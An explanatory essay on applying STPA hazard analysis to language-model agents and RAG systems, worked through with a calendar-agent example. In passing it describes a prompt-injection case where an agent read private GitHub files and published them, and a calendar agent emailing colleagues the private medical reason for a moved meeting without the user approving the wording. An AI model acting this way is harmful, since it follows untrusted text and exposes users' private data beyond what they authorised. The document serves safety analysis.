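# Applying STPA hazard analysis to systems built on language models

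## What STPA is and how it meets language models

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, the branch of safety engineering in which people work out how a system could cause harm before it does. It comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its standard reference is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018). Engineers use it widely in aviation, defence and the car industry, as Leveson reports in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), but less in chemical plants and refineries, which usually use an older method. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reports that people have only recently begun applying STPA to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day.

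Most older methods of hazard analysis start from the parts that might break. An analyst using STPA considers those failures and also looks for harm caused by the way the parts of a system control one another. This second kind of harm is more likely with a language model, a neural network trained to produce text. The model rarely breaks the way a pump does. It keeps producing fluent text, some of which instructs other software to do something nobody wanted.

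### Accidents without a broken part

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which is an accident model, meaning a set of assumptions about why accidents happen. STAMP itself gives no procedure. The traditional assumption is that accidents are chains of events in which one failure causes the next until somebody gets hurt. On this view, engineers prevent accidents by making parts more reliable or putting barriers between the events. Leveson keeps the chain as a special case and treats safety more broadly, as a problem of control. The system's behaviour must stay within certain limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and accidents happen when the people, machines and rules that should enforce those limits fail to do so.

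STAMP's central claim is therefore that a loss can occur even when every component works as designed. One of the Handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which slowed its descent with engines that had to stop the moment it landed. Its legs therefore had very sensitive sensors that signalled contact with the ground to the landing software. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal for the hardware, but the software's requirements did not mention it, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. Its engineers, however, had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

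It is fair to object that somebody did fail here, namely whoever wrote the requirements. Leveson and Thomas would not dispute it; they attribute such losses to flaws in the engineering process that lead to a flawed design. Their point is narrower. No sensor, engine or line of code departed from its specification, so going through the parts and asking how each might break does not lead naturally to the problem. (A careful analyst might still have thought to ask about a false touchdown signal. The older question just gives little help in getting there.)

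In STAMP's terms, the landing software was a *controller*, which can be a person, an organisation or a program. A controller issues *control actions* (commands or decisions) to a *controlled process* and receives *feedback* about the result. It uses the feedback to build a *process model*, its picture of the process's state. In a person this is a mental model, and in software it may be just a few variables. The lander's variables recorded a landing that had not happened. In many accidents, a controller acts reasonably on a false process model. Accidents can also happen when the process model is right but the decision rule is wrong, or when a good command never arrives.

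The scheme extends upwards to managers and regulators. Leveson applies it to the 2014 explosion at the Shell Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. An automatic protection system kept liquid out of the flare, as intended, but this trapped the gas that burst the reactor. Operators and designers believed that the catalyst could not react with the liquid used to warm it. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. Leveson traces the causes of the loss up through plant management to inspectors who mostly checked that the company had the right documents.

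Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce the limits, whereas the usual definition multiplies the probability of a failure by its severity. An STPA therefore produces a list of ways things can go wrong and requirements that would prevent them, but not a probability of harm.

### The four steps

Leveson and Thomas divide the method into four steps. Analysts link each result to the earlier result it came from, so a reader can trace a requirement at the end of the analysis back to the harm it guards against. They often have to go back and correct an earlier list after a late discovery.

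The first step is to define the purpose of the analysis. The analysts ask the stakeholders which *losses* they will not accept, such as death, injury, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. Next they draw the *system boundary* around what the designers or operators can influence, and name the *hazards*. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For the lander, the loss is the mission and a hazard might be "spacecraft descends too fast close to the surface". "Leg sensor gives a false signal" is not a hazard, because it describes a cause in one part of the system, and the analysts look for causes in a later step. They then turn each hazard into a *safety constraint*, a requirement that rules the hazard out. For the lander, the constraint is that the spacecraft must keep its speed under a stated limit all the way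 to the ground.

In the second step, the analysts draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what. Controllers with more authority sit higher in the diagram, so control actions run downwards and feedback runs upwards. The diagram shows functions, not wiring, and starts with little detail, so a flight crew can be one box until the analysts need to separate the pilots. An arrow means that a channel for the command exists or will be built, but it doesn't imply that the recipient obeys. This convention is useful when one of the boxes is a language model, which receives its instructions as text and might not follow them.

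The third step is the search for *unsafe control actions* (UCAs), control actions that lead to a hazard in a particular context. A controller can go wrong in four ways:

- it withholds an action that the situation requires;
- it gives an action that does harm in that situation;
- it gives a suitable action too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops a continuous action too soon or keeps it up too long.

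Whether a control action is unsafe depends on its context. Shutting down the engines is correct on the ground and fatal at 40 metres, and designers would never have included an action that was unsafe in every context. STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts keep a UCA on the list even if a safeguard would probably catch it. The Handbook requires each UCA to state its context and refer to the hazard it leads to. Analysts then rewrite each UCA as a constraint, as they do with hazards, but this constraint applies to one controller. For example, the landing software must not command engine shutdown before touchdown.

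The fourth step identifies *loss scenarios*, which give the causes of a UCA or the reasons why a correct control action would not take effect. In the lander example above, leg deployment produces a signal, software that is already running stores it as a touchdown, and the software is not required to discard it. This step leaves the most to the analyst's imagination, and it has been changing since the Handbook came out. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for building scenarios and reports that it is more rigorous and repeatable and frequently finds previously unknown flaws. The procedure also has more steps and rules, which take longer to teach.

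*STPA-Sec* is STPA applied to deliberate attacks as well as accidents. It adds little to the method. At the fourth step, the analysts also ask how an adversary could inject, block or falsify a command or feedback.

### Where the older methods start

Three older methods remain standard, and each starts from something different. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the components. Analysts list the ways each one can fail and trace the effects on the whole system, so the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* calls it a bottom-up approach. Fault tree analysis starts from one unwanted event, such as a tank receiving too little water, and works down through AND and OR gates to the pump and valve failures that would produce it. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from the intended operation of the plant and searches for deviations from it. The team pairs guidewords with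 physical parameters, so that "more" and "flow" give "increased flow", and asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. STPA starts from the losses and then works through the control actions, whether or not anything has failed or deviated.

Leveson and Thomas trace the difference to an assumption behind the older methods, which divide a system into components or events, study them separately and combine the results. This works if a component behaves the same alone as it does in the system and if feedback loops do not matter, which was close enough to the truth for electromechanical equipment. The assumption does not hold for software. Software also undermines the older methods' probability calculations, because a program does not fail at random with a measurable frequency.

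Teikari, who has no stake in STPA, reviewed all four methods for the Finnish nuclear sector in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (2014). Teikari was favourable to STPA on the whole, but noted that it requires more expertise in the method than FMEA or HAZOP and a great deal of information to build the model. Fault trees can produce failure probabilities, which some safety standards call for and STPA cannot supply. Teikari also found little experience with STPA that did not involve Leveson or Leveson's students. Twelve years later, Leveson still reports very few scientific comparisons between STPA and HAZOP, so the case for STPA rests more on its reasoning than on measurement.

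### What language models bring to the problem

A language model in use is nearly always one part of a larger system. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), for example, software fetches documents that seem relevant to a question and gives them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. An *agent* is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses and makes *tool calls*, which are requests to outside software to do something such as send an email or edit a record. In the loop that *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes, the model plans and decides each turn whether to call a tool, and the result of any call becomes part of its input for the next turn. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) likewise defines agents by the combination of model decisions, tool use and feedback from the environment.

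In STAMP terms, this is a control loop in which the agent is a controller, a tool call is a control action, and the tool's result is feedback. The text in the model's input largely serves as the process model, which creates a weakness that aircraft brakes do not have. *Prompt injection* is text in a model's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. In a case on the code-hosting site GitHub that Doshi and colleagues cite, injected instructions led an agent to read files in a private repository and then publish their contents in a public one. Reading a file and publishing a change are both legitimate operations, but performing them in this sequence caused harm.

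Doshi and colleagues conclude from such cases that the risk in agents lies less in single tool calls than in how tools, data and contexts combine. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) also proposes shifting attention from the alignment of the individual agent to the system around it, drawing on the practices that keep fallible human workers safe. *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026), from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, approaches the problem from security. It criticises red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, for concentrating on the generative model instead of the system and for having little connection to real-world harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) singles out UCAs of timing and duration as hard to handle, because an AI system may act much faster than the human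 who is supposed to control it.

These arguments suggest that STPA suits language models, but they don't show that it works in practice. STAMP's central claim, that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, is also harder to apply to a language model. "Works as designed" has a clear meaning for a pressure valve, but no specification settles which sentence a language model should produce for a given input. It is therefore often impossible to say whether the model failed or did what it was built to do. This is an immediate problem for an FMEA, because the analyst must list failure modes for a component whose correct behaviour is undefined. STPA mostly avoids the problem, because a control action counts as unsafe if it leads to a hazard in its context, and the analyst can judge that without deciding whether the model malfunctioned. The problem returns in the fourth step,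 where the analyst must explain why the model would act that way.

The people who deploy such a system may also have to write a *safety case*, an evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An STPA can supply part of that evidence.

### Three arrangements that are easy to confuse

"STPA with language models" can mean three different things, and titles and abstracts do not always make clear which one is at issue.

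| Arrangement | System under analysis | Who drafts the analysis | A UCA it might turn up |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA of a system containing a language model | An agent or RAG system, with its tools and users | Usually people | The agent emails colleagues the details of a private medical appointment |
| A language model drafting an STPA | Any other system, with or without AI in it | A language model, with more or less human help | The landing software shuts down the engines above the surface |
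| STPA of the drafting tool | The language model, the software around it and the person reviewing its output | People, or the tool itself | The reviewer accepts a list of hazards that is incomplete |

Doshi and colleagues give a clear example of STPA applied to a system containing a language model. Their calendar agent resolves scheduling conflicts using three tools, which list events, change events and send email. A user enters an appointment for the treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason when it notifies the user's colleagues. No attacker is involved, and no tool malfunctions. The analysis treats the language model as one component of the control structure and examines how its actions can affect the people around it.

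A language model that drafts the analysis replaces or assists a human analyst, and the system under study may contain no AI. Diemert and Weber (2023) tried an early version, which they called co-hazard analysis, in which a human analyst discusses the possible causes of a hazard with ChatGPT. Thomas (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, gave ChatGPT the Handbook and asked for the losses and hazards of a communications satellite. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out the method on their own. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) builds the model into software that also tracks which result came from which. These studies measure the quality of a document. The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS distinguishes this use from AI in the operational system,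 and notes in *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* that it raises its own questions about review and how the output enters a safety case.

An STPA of the drafting tool applies the method to the arrangement just described. The tool is itself a system containing a language model, so this is a special case of the first row of the table. It has its own row because a bad hazard list hurts nobody until engineers build something based on it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) treats the language model, the automatic checks on its output and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards it identifies include a report that is emailed while errors in it are still unresolved, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. It derives 29 rules for the tool from these hazards. The paper also says that earlier work had analysed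 every system except the tool. That is nearly right, but Thomas's 2024 slides end with a small STPA of a human facilitator overseeing ChatGPT. In one scenario, the facilitator leaves errors uncorrected after believing ChatGPT's assurances that it has caught all the common mistakes. Thomas labels his model of the system simplified and incomplete, and it covers a single control loop.

*Integrating STPA with Large Language Models*, which uses a household smoke alarm as its main example, also divides the subject into three, but differently. One part is STPA of systems containing a language model. The other two are ways of using a model to draft an analysis. In one, the model assists an analyst, which the paper accepts. In the other, the model infers the whole analysis directly from a text description, which the paper treats as unreliable because two systems can share a vocabulary but differ in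 their causal structure. The paper does not cover STPA of the drafting tool. It warns that a long and fluent list of hazards creates an illusion of completeness and calls for human review, but it does not examine how the reviewer might fail. The smoke alarm contains no language model, and the paper reports no trial of using one to analyze the alarm.

All three arrangements can occur in one project. Suppose a company wants an STPA of its calendar agent and has a language model write the first draft. The system being analyzed contains a language model, a language model drafted the analysis, and whether to trust the analysis depends partly on how the drafting tool and its reviewer can go wrong. Evidence about one arrangement does not settle questions about the others. If ChatGPT writes poor hazards for a satellite, that does not show that STPA is unsuitable for agents, and a sound STPA of the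 calendar agent by human experts would not show that a language model could have written it.

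## Choosing the losses, hazards and system boundary

An analyst has to decide what counts as harm before looking for its causes. This is fairly easy for an aircraft, since everyone agrees that a crash is a loss. A system built on a language model may injure nobody and still expose a secret, mislead a reader or serve one group of people worse than another. In the Handbook, Leveson and Thomas count any outcome as a loss if some stakeholder finds it unacceptable, and their examples include lost customer satisfaction. They give less help with deciding which losses to include for a particular product.

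### From stakeholders to losses

The Handbook's procedure is to list the stakeholders, ask what each values, and turn each value into a loss. Doshi and colleagues follow it for their calendar agent, which runs after every edit to a user's calendar and resolves any conflict the edit creates. The agent uses a language model instead of fixed rules because conflicts seldom have a single right answer. A meeting can move, start late or be dropped, and the agent may have to negotiate a new time by email. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with a narrow job because precise safety requirements are hard to write for an agent that might do anything.

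Before the agent leaked the medical appointment, it asked the user about only part of what it was going to do. It found that the new event, titled "STD treatment appointment", clashed with an hour-long meeting with Bob, and it offered to move the meeting to three o'clock. The user agreed to the new time, but the exchange doesn't show anyone approving the wording of the email to colleagues.

The user is a direct stakeholder who values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees are indirect stakeholders who value timely communication, so another loss is a delay in hearing about changes. Doshi and colleagues give only these two losses as examples. They also mention that the agent might move a high-priority meeting or delete a critical event, which can be restated as a third loss in the same way. The table adds another group of stakeholders, people who are mentioned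 in an event but not invited to it, such as a job applicant.

| Loss | Stakeholder | What they value | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-1 | The user, and anyone an event mentions | Privacy | Private information leaks |
| L-2 | Other attendees | Timely communication | News of a change comes late or never |
| L-3 | The user and other attendees | A calendar they can rely on | Someone misses an important commitment |

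Preventing one of these losses can cause another. An agent that never sends email cannot leak anything by email, but it leaves attendees waiting in an empty room when a meeting moves. Doshi and colleagues decide which losses matter enough to address and write requirements for them, which they later turn into rules that software can enforce. They require the agent to notify attendees promptly after every change. The email may give the event's time, location, title and description, but no private information, such as a personal reason for the change, unless the user authorises it. The permitted title is presumably that of the meeting that moved, not that of the appointment that displaced it.

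The list can grow very long. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used the same inversion on a ChatGPT-based assistant that recommends hiking trails. With a language model's help, they listed 20 stakeholders, including local businesses, and derived 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. They note that the analysis can quickly become unmanageable. Some of their losses, such as "lack of personalization", are disappointments that few people would call unacceptable. But the wide search also turned up a hazard they say they would not otherwise have anticipated, namely that the assistant recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. It seems best to list stakeholders generously and then remove losses from the list, stating the reason for each removal.

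### Wording a hazard

Leveson and Thomas give a simple rule for wording a hazard. It names the system, states an unsafe condition, and refers to the losses that the condition can lead to. Three hazards for the calendar agent might read:

- H-1: The calendar system sends private information to someone who is not entitled to it. [L-1]
- H-2: The calendar system leaves an attendee with wrong or outdated details of an event. [L-2, L-3]
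- H-3: The calendar system moves or deletes an event against the user's wishes. [L-3]

An incorrect version of H-1 would be "The language model fails to notice that an event title is sensitive." This names one component and describes a cause, as does "The model hallucinates." An analyst who starts from the incorrect version will think about how well the model recognises sensitive titles, and may never ask why the listing tool returns the full details of every event, or whether the user had a chance to read the email before it went out. The correct H-1 covers all of these causes, as well as an attacker's injected instruction, because it doesn't specify a cause.

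Other wordings also fail as hazards. "The agent behaves unsafely" is circular, since the hazards should define what unsafe means. "The calendar contains medical appointments" describes a state that could contribute to a loss, but the system has to be in that state to do its job, just as an aircraft has to fly. "A colleague spreads gossip" describes something outside the designers' control.

The hazard is easy to tell from the loss when the harm is physical. If a chemical plant releases a toxic gas while the wind is blowing away from the town, the hazard occurs without the loss. The distinction is harder to see with information, but it still holds. An email about the appointment leaks nothing if its only recipient already knows. The analyst lists the hazard anyway, because the designers can control what the system sends but not what colleagues already know.

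This closeness affects the safety constraints. The Handbook describes constraints that forbid a hazard and constraints that limit the damage once it has occurred. Two aircraft that come too close can still turn away from each other, but nobody can reliably recall a sent email. The second kind of constraint therefore offers little for H-1, and safety depends almost entirely on preventing the hazard.

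Leveson and Thomas also advise against constraints that prescribe a particular solution, and suggest grouping hazards once there are more than seven to ten. The trail assistant's list follows neither piece of advice. It has 50 hazards, and one of them is that the system lacks a centralised dashboard for monitoring performance and feedback. Inverting that hazard gives the constraint "build a dashboard", which prescribes a solution without identifying the harm it should prevent.

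### The PHASE study

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) found only a handful of earlier examples when they adapted STPA to AI in *From Silos to Systems*. They applied the method to three systems and used what they learned to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). One system uses linear regression to warn Dutch clinicians of sepsis in premature babies. Another, under development in Canada, sets insulin doses by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The third, the only generative one, is text-to-image software that artists use for storyboards. None of the three is a language model or an agent, so the study supports the use of STPA on language models only by analogy.

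The lead author learned about the sepsis system from a published paper and one meeting with the developer and a data scientist. For the insulin system, the lead author met monthly with two researchers, one of whom had developed such algorithms. For the storyboard system, the lead author used eight interviews and a 15-person workshop that included artists and people involved in building the models. The study does not mention consulting patients or parents about the two medical systems, although the losses it lists for those systems include patients' privacy, comfort and autonomy.

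Rismani and colleagues sorted the losses into three kinds. *Safety-critical* losses are the traditional ones, such as the death of a baby. *Performance-related* losses include wasted time, wasted money and damage to a physician's reputation. *Sociotechnical* losses are harms to individuals and groups that fit neither description, such as a patient's loss of privacy. The storyboard case had no safety-critical losses, and its list begins with the loss of creativity, diversity and accessibility. Rismani and colleagues concluded that a list of losses made for one AI system does not carry over to another.

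They also drew three system boundaries for each case, placing them where somebody could exercise control. For the sepsis and storyboard systems, the boundaries enclosed data collection, model development, and use of the model. For the insulin system, they enclosed model development, the algorithm while it controls the dose, and the patient's use of the device. They noticed that drawing a boundary around the model itself is difficult because developers choose the architecture and training data but do not control what the model learns, and sometimes do not understand it. An analyst can therefore require a company to do things within its influence, such as testing a language model, limiting its tools or checking its output. A constraint such as "the model must understand privacy" does not specify what anyone should do.

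The boundary also affects whether a hazard is correctly worded, so an analyst has to set it before judging the hazards. One of the sepsis hazards is that the system creates a model or output that nobody can interpret. If the boundary encloses clinical use, this is only a cause of a hazard, because an unexplained alarm harms a baby only when a clinician responds to it wrongly. If it encloses model development instead, the model is what the system produces, so the same sentence describes a condition of the whole system, as a hazard should.

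Rismani and colleagues report that STPA's concepts applied readily to all three cases. They were judging their own adaptation, and they did not compare it with another method. Four students tried out an early draft of the guideline.

### Taxonomies and affected people

Rismani and colleagues recommend both published harm taxonomies and participatory research as sources of losses. The taxonomies take much less work to use. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) summarises several, including one by Shelby and colleagues with five categories: how a system represents people, how it allocates resources and opportunities, how well it serves different users, how it affects relations between people, and how it affects society. Checking the calendar agent against such a list raises questions that the table above does not, such as whether the agent handles event titles worse in some languages, or whether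 it keeps moving the meetings of junior staff because nobody marks them as important.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness in AI and AI safety, acknowledges, however, that existing taxonomies probably overrepresent the views of AI developers and miss what is specific to a deployment or a community. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 800 measures of AI systems' ethical and social effects and found that researchers typically consider only a narrow set of hazards for each type of harm. Similarly, an analyst who lists "privacy" and one well-known way of losing it may wrongly feel that the subject is fully covered.

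People who live with a harm can supply the missing detail. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) drew on five online workshops with more than 100 people with disabilities and on hands-on testing of models. In one example, a model tells a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. Any taxonomy has a place for physical injury, but someone who knows how blind people cook is more likely to think of this hazard. The paper also lists as harms pity, worse answers once a user discloses a disability, and replies that feed a user's anxiety. Contributors with disabilities could in effect veto a category that the affected people did not recognise as meaningful.

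Workshops can also miss some affected people. Kim and colleagues recruited through a network of disabled employees, so they probably had few participants without jobs. Affected people also disagree with each other. Four evaluators with experience of disability judged 525 responses, with two evaluators per response, and the pairs disagreed on 143. Their agreement on pity was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Affected people can add to a list of losses, but analysts shouldn't expect them to agree on what belongs on it.

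A cheaper way to hear from users is to read what they have already written. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. These covered the risks experts had already named and added more specific ones, including distinct forms of privacy violation and grief at the discontinuation of an AI companion. An analyst looking for bad outputs would be unlikely to think of switching the system off as a source of harm. Reddit's users are younger, more male, more American and better educated than the public, and the filter that selected the posts let in irrelevant ones. In a check of 100 posts, about three in ten of those it had flagged were not about AI harm. The approach also finds only harms that somebody has already experienced or worried about, so for a new product it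 can draw only on posts about similar products.

Most teams can reasonably start with a taxonomy and then talk to people about the specific product. For the calendar agent, the most useful person to ask may be a colleague who has never used it but receives its emails.

### Where to draw the boundary

The company that builds a calendar agent may well rent the language model from a supplier. The company can then choose the model and write its instructions, but cannot retrain it. The Handbook advises including whatever the designers have some control over, which does not settle whether the model belongs inside the system boundary. The hazards in this table are illustrations.

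| What the boundary encloses | A hazard it brings into view | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, its tools and the user | The system sends private information to someone who is not entitled to it | Nobody in the company acts on complaints about earlier leaks |
| The company that runs the agent as well | The company keeps the agent running unchanged after people report a leak | The supplier replaces the model, and the agent starts treating event titles differently |
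| The model supplier as well | The model in service differs from the one the company tested | The details of which tool passes which event to whom |

Analysts with limited time tend to describe a large system in general terms, so they may miss the details in the last row even though a wide boundary does not exclude them. A wide boundary also produces constraints that nobody taking part in the analysis can carry out. For example, a supplier who takes no part is not bound by the constraint "the supplier must announce changes to the model" unless the company writes it into a contract. With a narrow boundary, the analyst can at least record the same point as an assumption and name someone to check it.

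*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* analyses the use of coding agents inside a frontier AI company and draws the system boundary around the whole company. One of the hazards it lists is that the safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the deployed model. An analysis of the agent alone might well take the safeguards as given and miss this hazard.

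The same analysis defines its losses from the company's point of view, and acknowledges that this appears to understate the stakes. A stolen model is lost intellectual property to the company and may mean uncontrolled proliferation for everyone else. The paper keeps these two levels separate on the grounds that mixing them would make the analysis too diffuse to yield usable requirements. That concern is reasonable for hazards, but the Handbook does not restrict losses in the same way. In its nuclear example, deaths among residents of a nearby city count as a loss even though the engineers control neither the wind nor the city's location. An analyst can therefore keep the system boundary narrow and still count losses to outsiders. If the only loss defined for the calendar agent is damage to the company's reputation, a leak that never becomes public would not count as a loss.

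Outsiders may also notice that the boundary is too small. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The tool applies fixed legal rules and contains no language model. Eight people took part, from the municipality, the ombudsman's office (which mediates between citizens and the city) and civil society organisations, but none were benefit claimants. They helped the researchers find hazards that the city's public register of algorithms did not reveal. For instance, the city may handle complaints one at a time, so that nobody notices a systematic error, and citizens may lack the information they need to contest a wrong decision. A boundary around the software would have left out both hazards. However, the participants' main task was to map the system,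 and the researchers then wrote up the losses and hazards.

*Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, an earlier paper from the same group (de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025), argues more generally that leaving something out of a model of a system is a political choice, and that one should ask where the boundary lies and who drew it. For a job recommender, a boundary around the algorithm includes the less relevant vacancies it shows to some applicants, but not the resulting harm to careers or the caseworkers who have to explain the results.

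### Who decides what counts as a loss

One objection is that in step one the analyst settles contested questions of value and then presents the answer as engineering. Safety engineering can't determine how much delay for attendees is acceptable to protect a user's privacy. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon acknowledge in the PHASE study that the analysts' own values affect the result. The Handbook formally gives the decision to the stakeholders, but it also allows management, regulators or customers to define the losses. Whoever organises the analysis will usually decide who counts as a stakeholder.

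The usual reply is that STPA puts these choices on record. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* accepts that different analysts would plausibly arrive at different hazards, but says the method is meant to make such judgements auditable, not to eliminate them. The references in brackets let readers trace each requirement back to the losses behind it. A reader who thinks L-2 is trivial can find every requirement that rests on it alone and propose dropping those requirements, and one who thinks L-1 matters most can rank the requirements accordingly. Leveson and Thomas also ask analysts to write down any losses they have deliberately excluded. A team that skips step one still makes all these choices when it writes the agent's instructions and picks its tools, but it usually doesn't record them.

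A record of the analysts' choices lets others dispute them, but it covers only the choices the analysts knew they were making. If nobody thought of a loss, the record has no entry for it. The record also has to make sense to the people who might object. In the Dutch welfare study, the ombudsman's staff added the least to the system maps. One of them said "our work is more about the human interest" and called the systems view a completely different way of thinking.

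Giving affected people power over the list of losses would answer the objection better than recording it. The veto in *DisaBench* gives some of that power, but it can only remove categories. In an STPA, it would be more useful to let an affected person add a loss that the company would prefer to leave out. The Handbook's definition allows this, since a loss can be anything unacceptable to any stakeholder, but its guidance on step one gives no procedure for when management disagrees.

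## Drawing the control structure around a language model

The second step of an STPA produces the control structure. Most of the arrows around a language model are easy to draw, because somebody designed the tools, filters and approval buttons. The model's own box is harder to fill in, because its process model and decision rule come from training and nobody can simply read them off.

### How analysts build the diagram

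Leveson and Thomas begin with a few boxes and give each controller responsibilities, which divide up the safety constraints from the first step. Each responsibility implies certain control actions, as well as information the controller must have and the feedback that provides it. For example, an aircraft's brake computer has to pulse the brakes in a skid. It must detect the skid to do this, so it needs the wheel speeds. If the design leaves them out, the analyst has found a flaw before listing any UCAs.

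People need feedback as well. One of the Handbook's examples is a flight simulator whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops. The simulator's software left this out, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. Stronger pedals or more training would have addressed the breakage but not the missing feedback that caused it.

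Leveson and Thomas reserve the word "control" for purposeful decisions towards a goal, usually made by someone with authority over the thing below and some means of supervising it. Some arrows in the diagram can provoke a reaction without being control. A high temperature reading can make a controller switch on a fan, and a pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond, but neither the reading nor the pilot is in charge. This distinction matters more for a language model than for a brake computer because the model receives its user's instructions and a stranger's email as text in the same input. The diagram therefore has to record a difference in authority that the model's behaviour may not reflect.

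### Three positions for a language model

A language model can be a controller, a controlled process, or an adviser whose output is feedback to a person. Its position in the control structure determines whose control actions the analyst examines. The leaked medical appointment from the calendar example illustrates the difference.

| Position of the model | Whose control actions come under examination | What the analyst might find |
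|---|---|---|
| Controller | The agent's | The agent sends an email that gives a private reason for the change |
| Controlled process | Those of the people and filters that steer the model | The company leaves the agent running after complaints about earlier leaks |
| Adviser | Those of the person who acts on the output | The user approves the new time without seeing the email |

An agent that makes tool calls is a controller, and drawing it as one lets analysts examine each tool call. Tetteh and colleagues drew the model in their drafting tool this way and found hazards such as a model call missing from the log. The risk is that analysts write a long list of things the model must not do, even though the model may not follow it.

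Hong and colleagues treat the model in their hiking assistant as an unreliable controlled process, which data scientists control by changing the model version or the prompt. The unsafe control actions are therefore the data scientists' actions, such as switching to a version that is worse at mentioning closed trails. An analysis of the assistant's answers alone would not examine that decision. But this structure represents the model's own bad output only as a process failing to respond as its controllers intended, so analysts can easily overlook a dangerous sequence of tool calls.

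The adviser position suits question-answering systems. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) gives an early example, a system that answers military planners' questions about orders of more than 100 pages. The planner makes the decision, and a wrong answer is bad feedback, like a faulty instrument reading.

Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, worked out this position in more detail for the US Department of Defense. In their fictional case, an intelligence analyst queries a RAG system, reads the output, then acts on it. They reduced what could go wrong to six "critical hazard scenarios". Two concern misuse by the user, and one concerns unacceptable content in reply to an innocent question. In the other three, bad output goes unnoticed, the user cannot correct it, or the user relies on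 the system too much or too little. They rated only unnoticed bad output high for both technical risk and effect on the mission.

Half of their scenarios are therefore about what a person does with an answer, which a test of the model alone would not cover. Under the Handbook's rules, though, several of the six are causes rather than hazards, since over-reliance describes one user and not the state of the whole system. Their diagram also runs only from query to harm, with no arrow showing how the intelligence analyst would learn that an earlier answer was wrong.

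A language model can hold several positions in the control structure at once. In the Handbook, aircraft automation controls the aircraft's systems and takes commands from the flight crew. The calendar agent likewise controls the calendar and takes commands from the user, but it also advises the user when it suggests a three o'clock slot. The analyst can draw an arrow for each of these relationships rather than choosing one.

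### The calendar agent's control structure

Doshi and colleagues describe the calendar agent's tools and requirements but don't include a control diagram. The control structure in this table extends their example, and the last column shows which parts they describe and which are added here.

| From | To | What passes | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Agent | Approval or refusal of a change; permission to reveal a private detail | Control action | Published |
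| Agent | User | A proposed change | Feedback | Published |
| Agent | User | A report of what it has done | Feedback | Added |
| User | Calendar | A new or edited event | Control action | Published |
| Calendar | User | The events on display | Feedback | Added |
| Agent | Calendar | A request for the list of events; a change to an event | Control action | Published |
| Calendar | Agent | The news that someone has edited an event; the details of all events | Feedback | Published |
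| Calendar | Agent | Confirmation that a change took effect | Feedback | Added |
| Agent | Attendees | An email about a change | Control action | Published |
| Attendees | User | Replies and complaints | Feedback | Added |
| Attendees | Calendar | Invitations, acceptances and refusals | Other input | Added |

The user is at the top, the agent is in the middle, and the calendar and attendees are at the bottom. The three tools have no boxes of their own because they make no decisions. They carry commands from the agent and bring information back to it, so they correspond to actuators and sensors.

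It is debatable whether the email to attendees is a control action, because the agent has no authority over Bob, who can refuse to come at three. Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes of this kind usually do little damage. An analyst who mislabels a command as feedback will still ask, in the fourth step, what happens if it is late or missing. A leak seems to be an exception, because the harm comes from the message arriving. The user loses privacy when Bob's colleagues read about the appointment, even if they do nothing unsafe afterward. Drawing the email as a control action makes the analyst ask when sending it does harm.

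The diagram already shows several gaps. Doshi and colleagues want an agent that can negotiate new times by email. The agent can start a negotiation, but none of its three tools reads email. If Bob writes back that three o'clock is impossible, the reply goes to the user, and the agent finds out only if Bob also declines in the calendar and the agent checks the calendar again.

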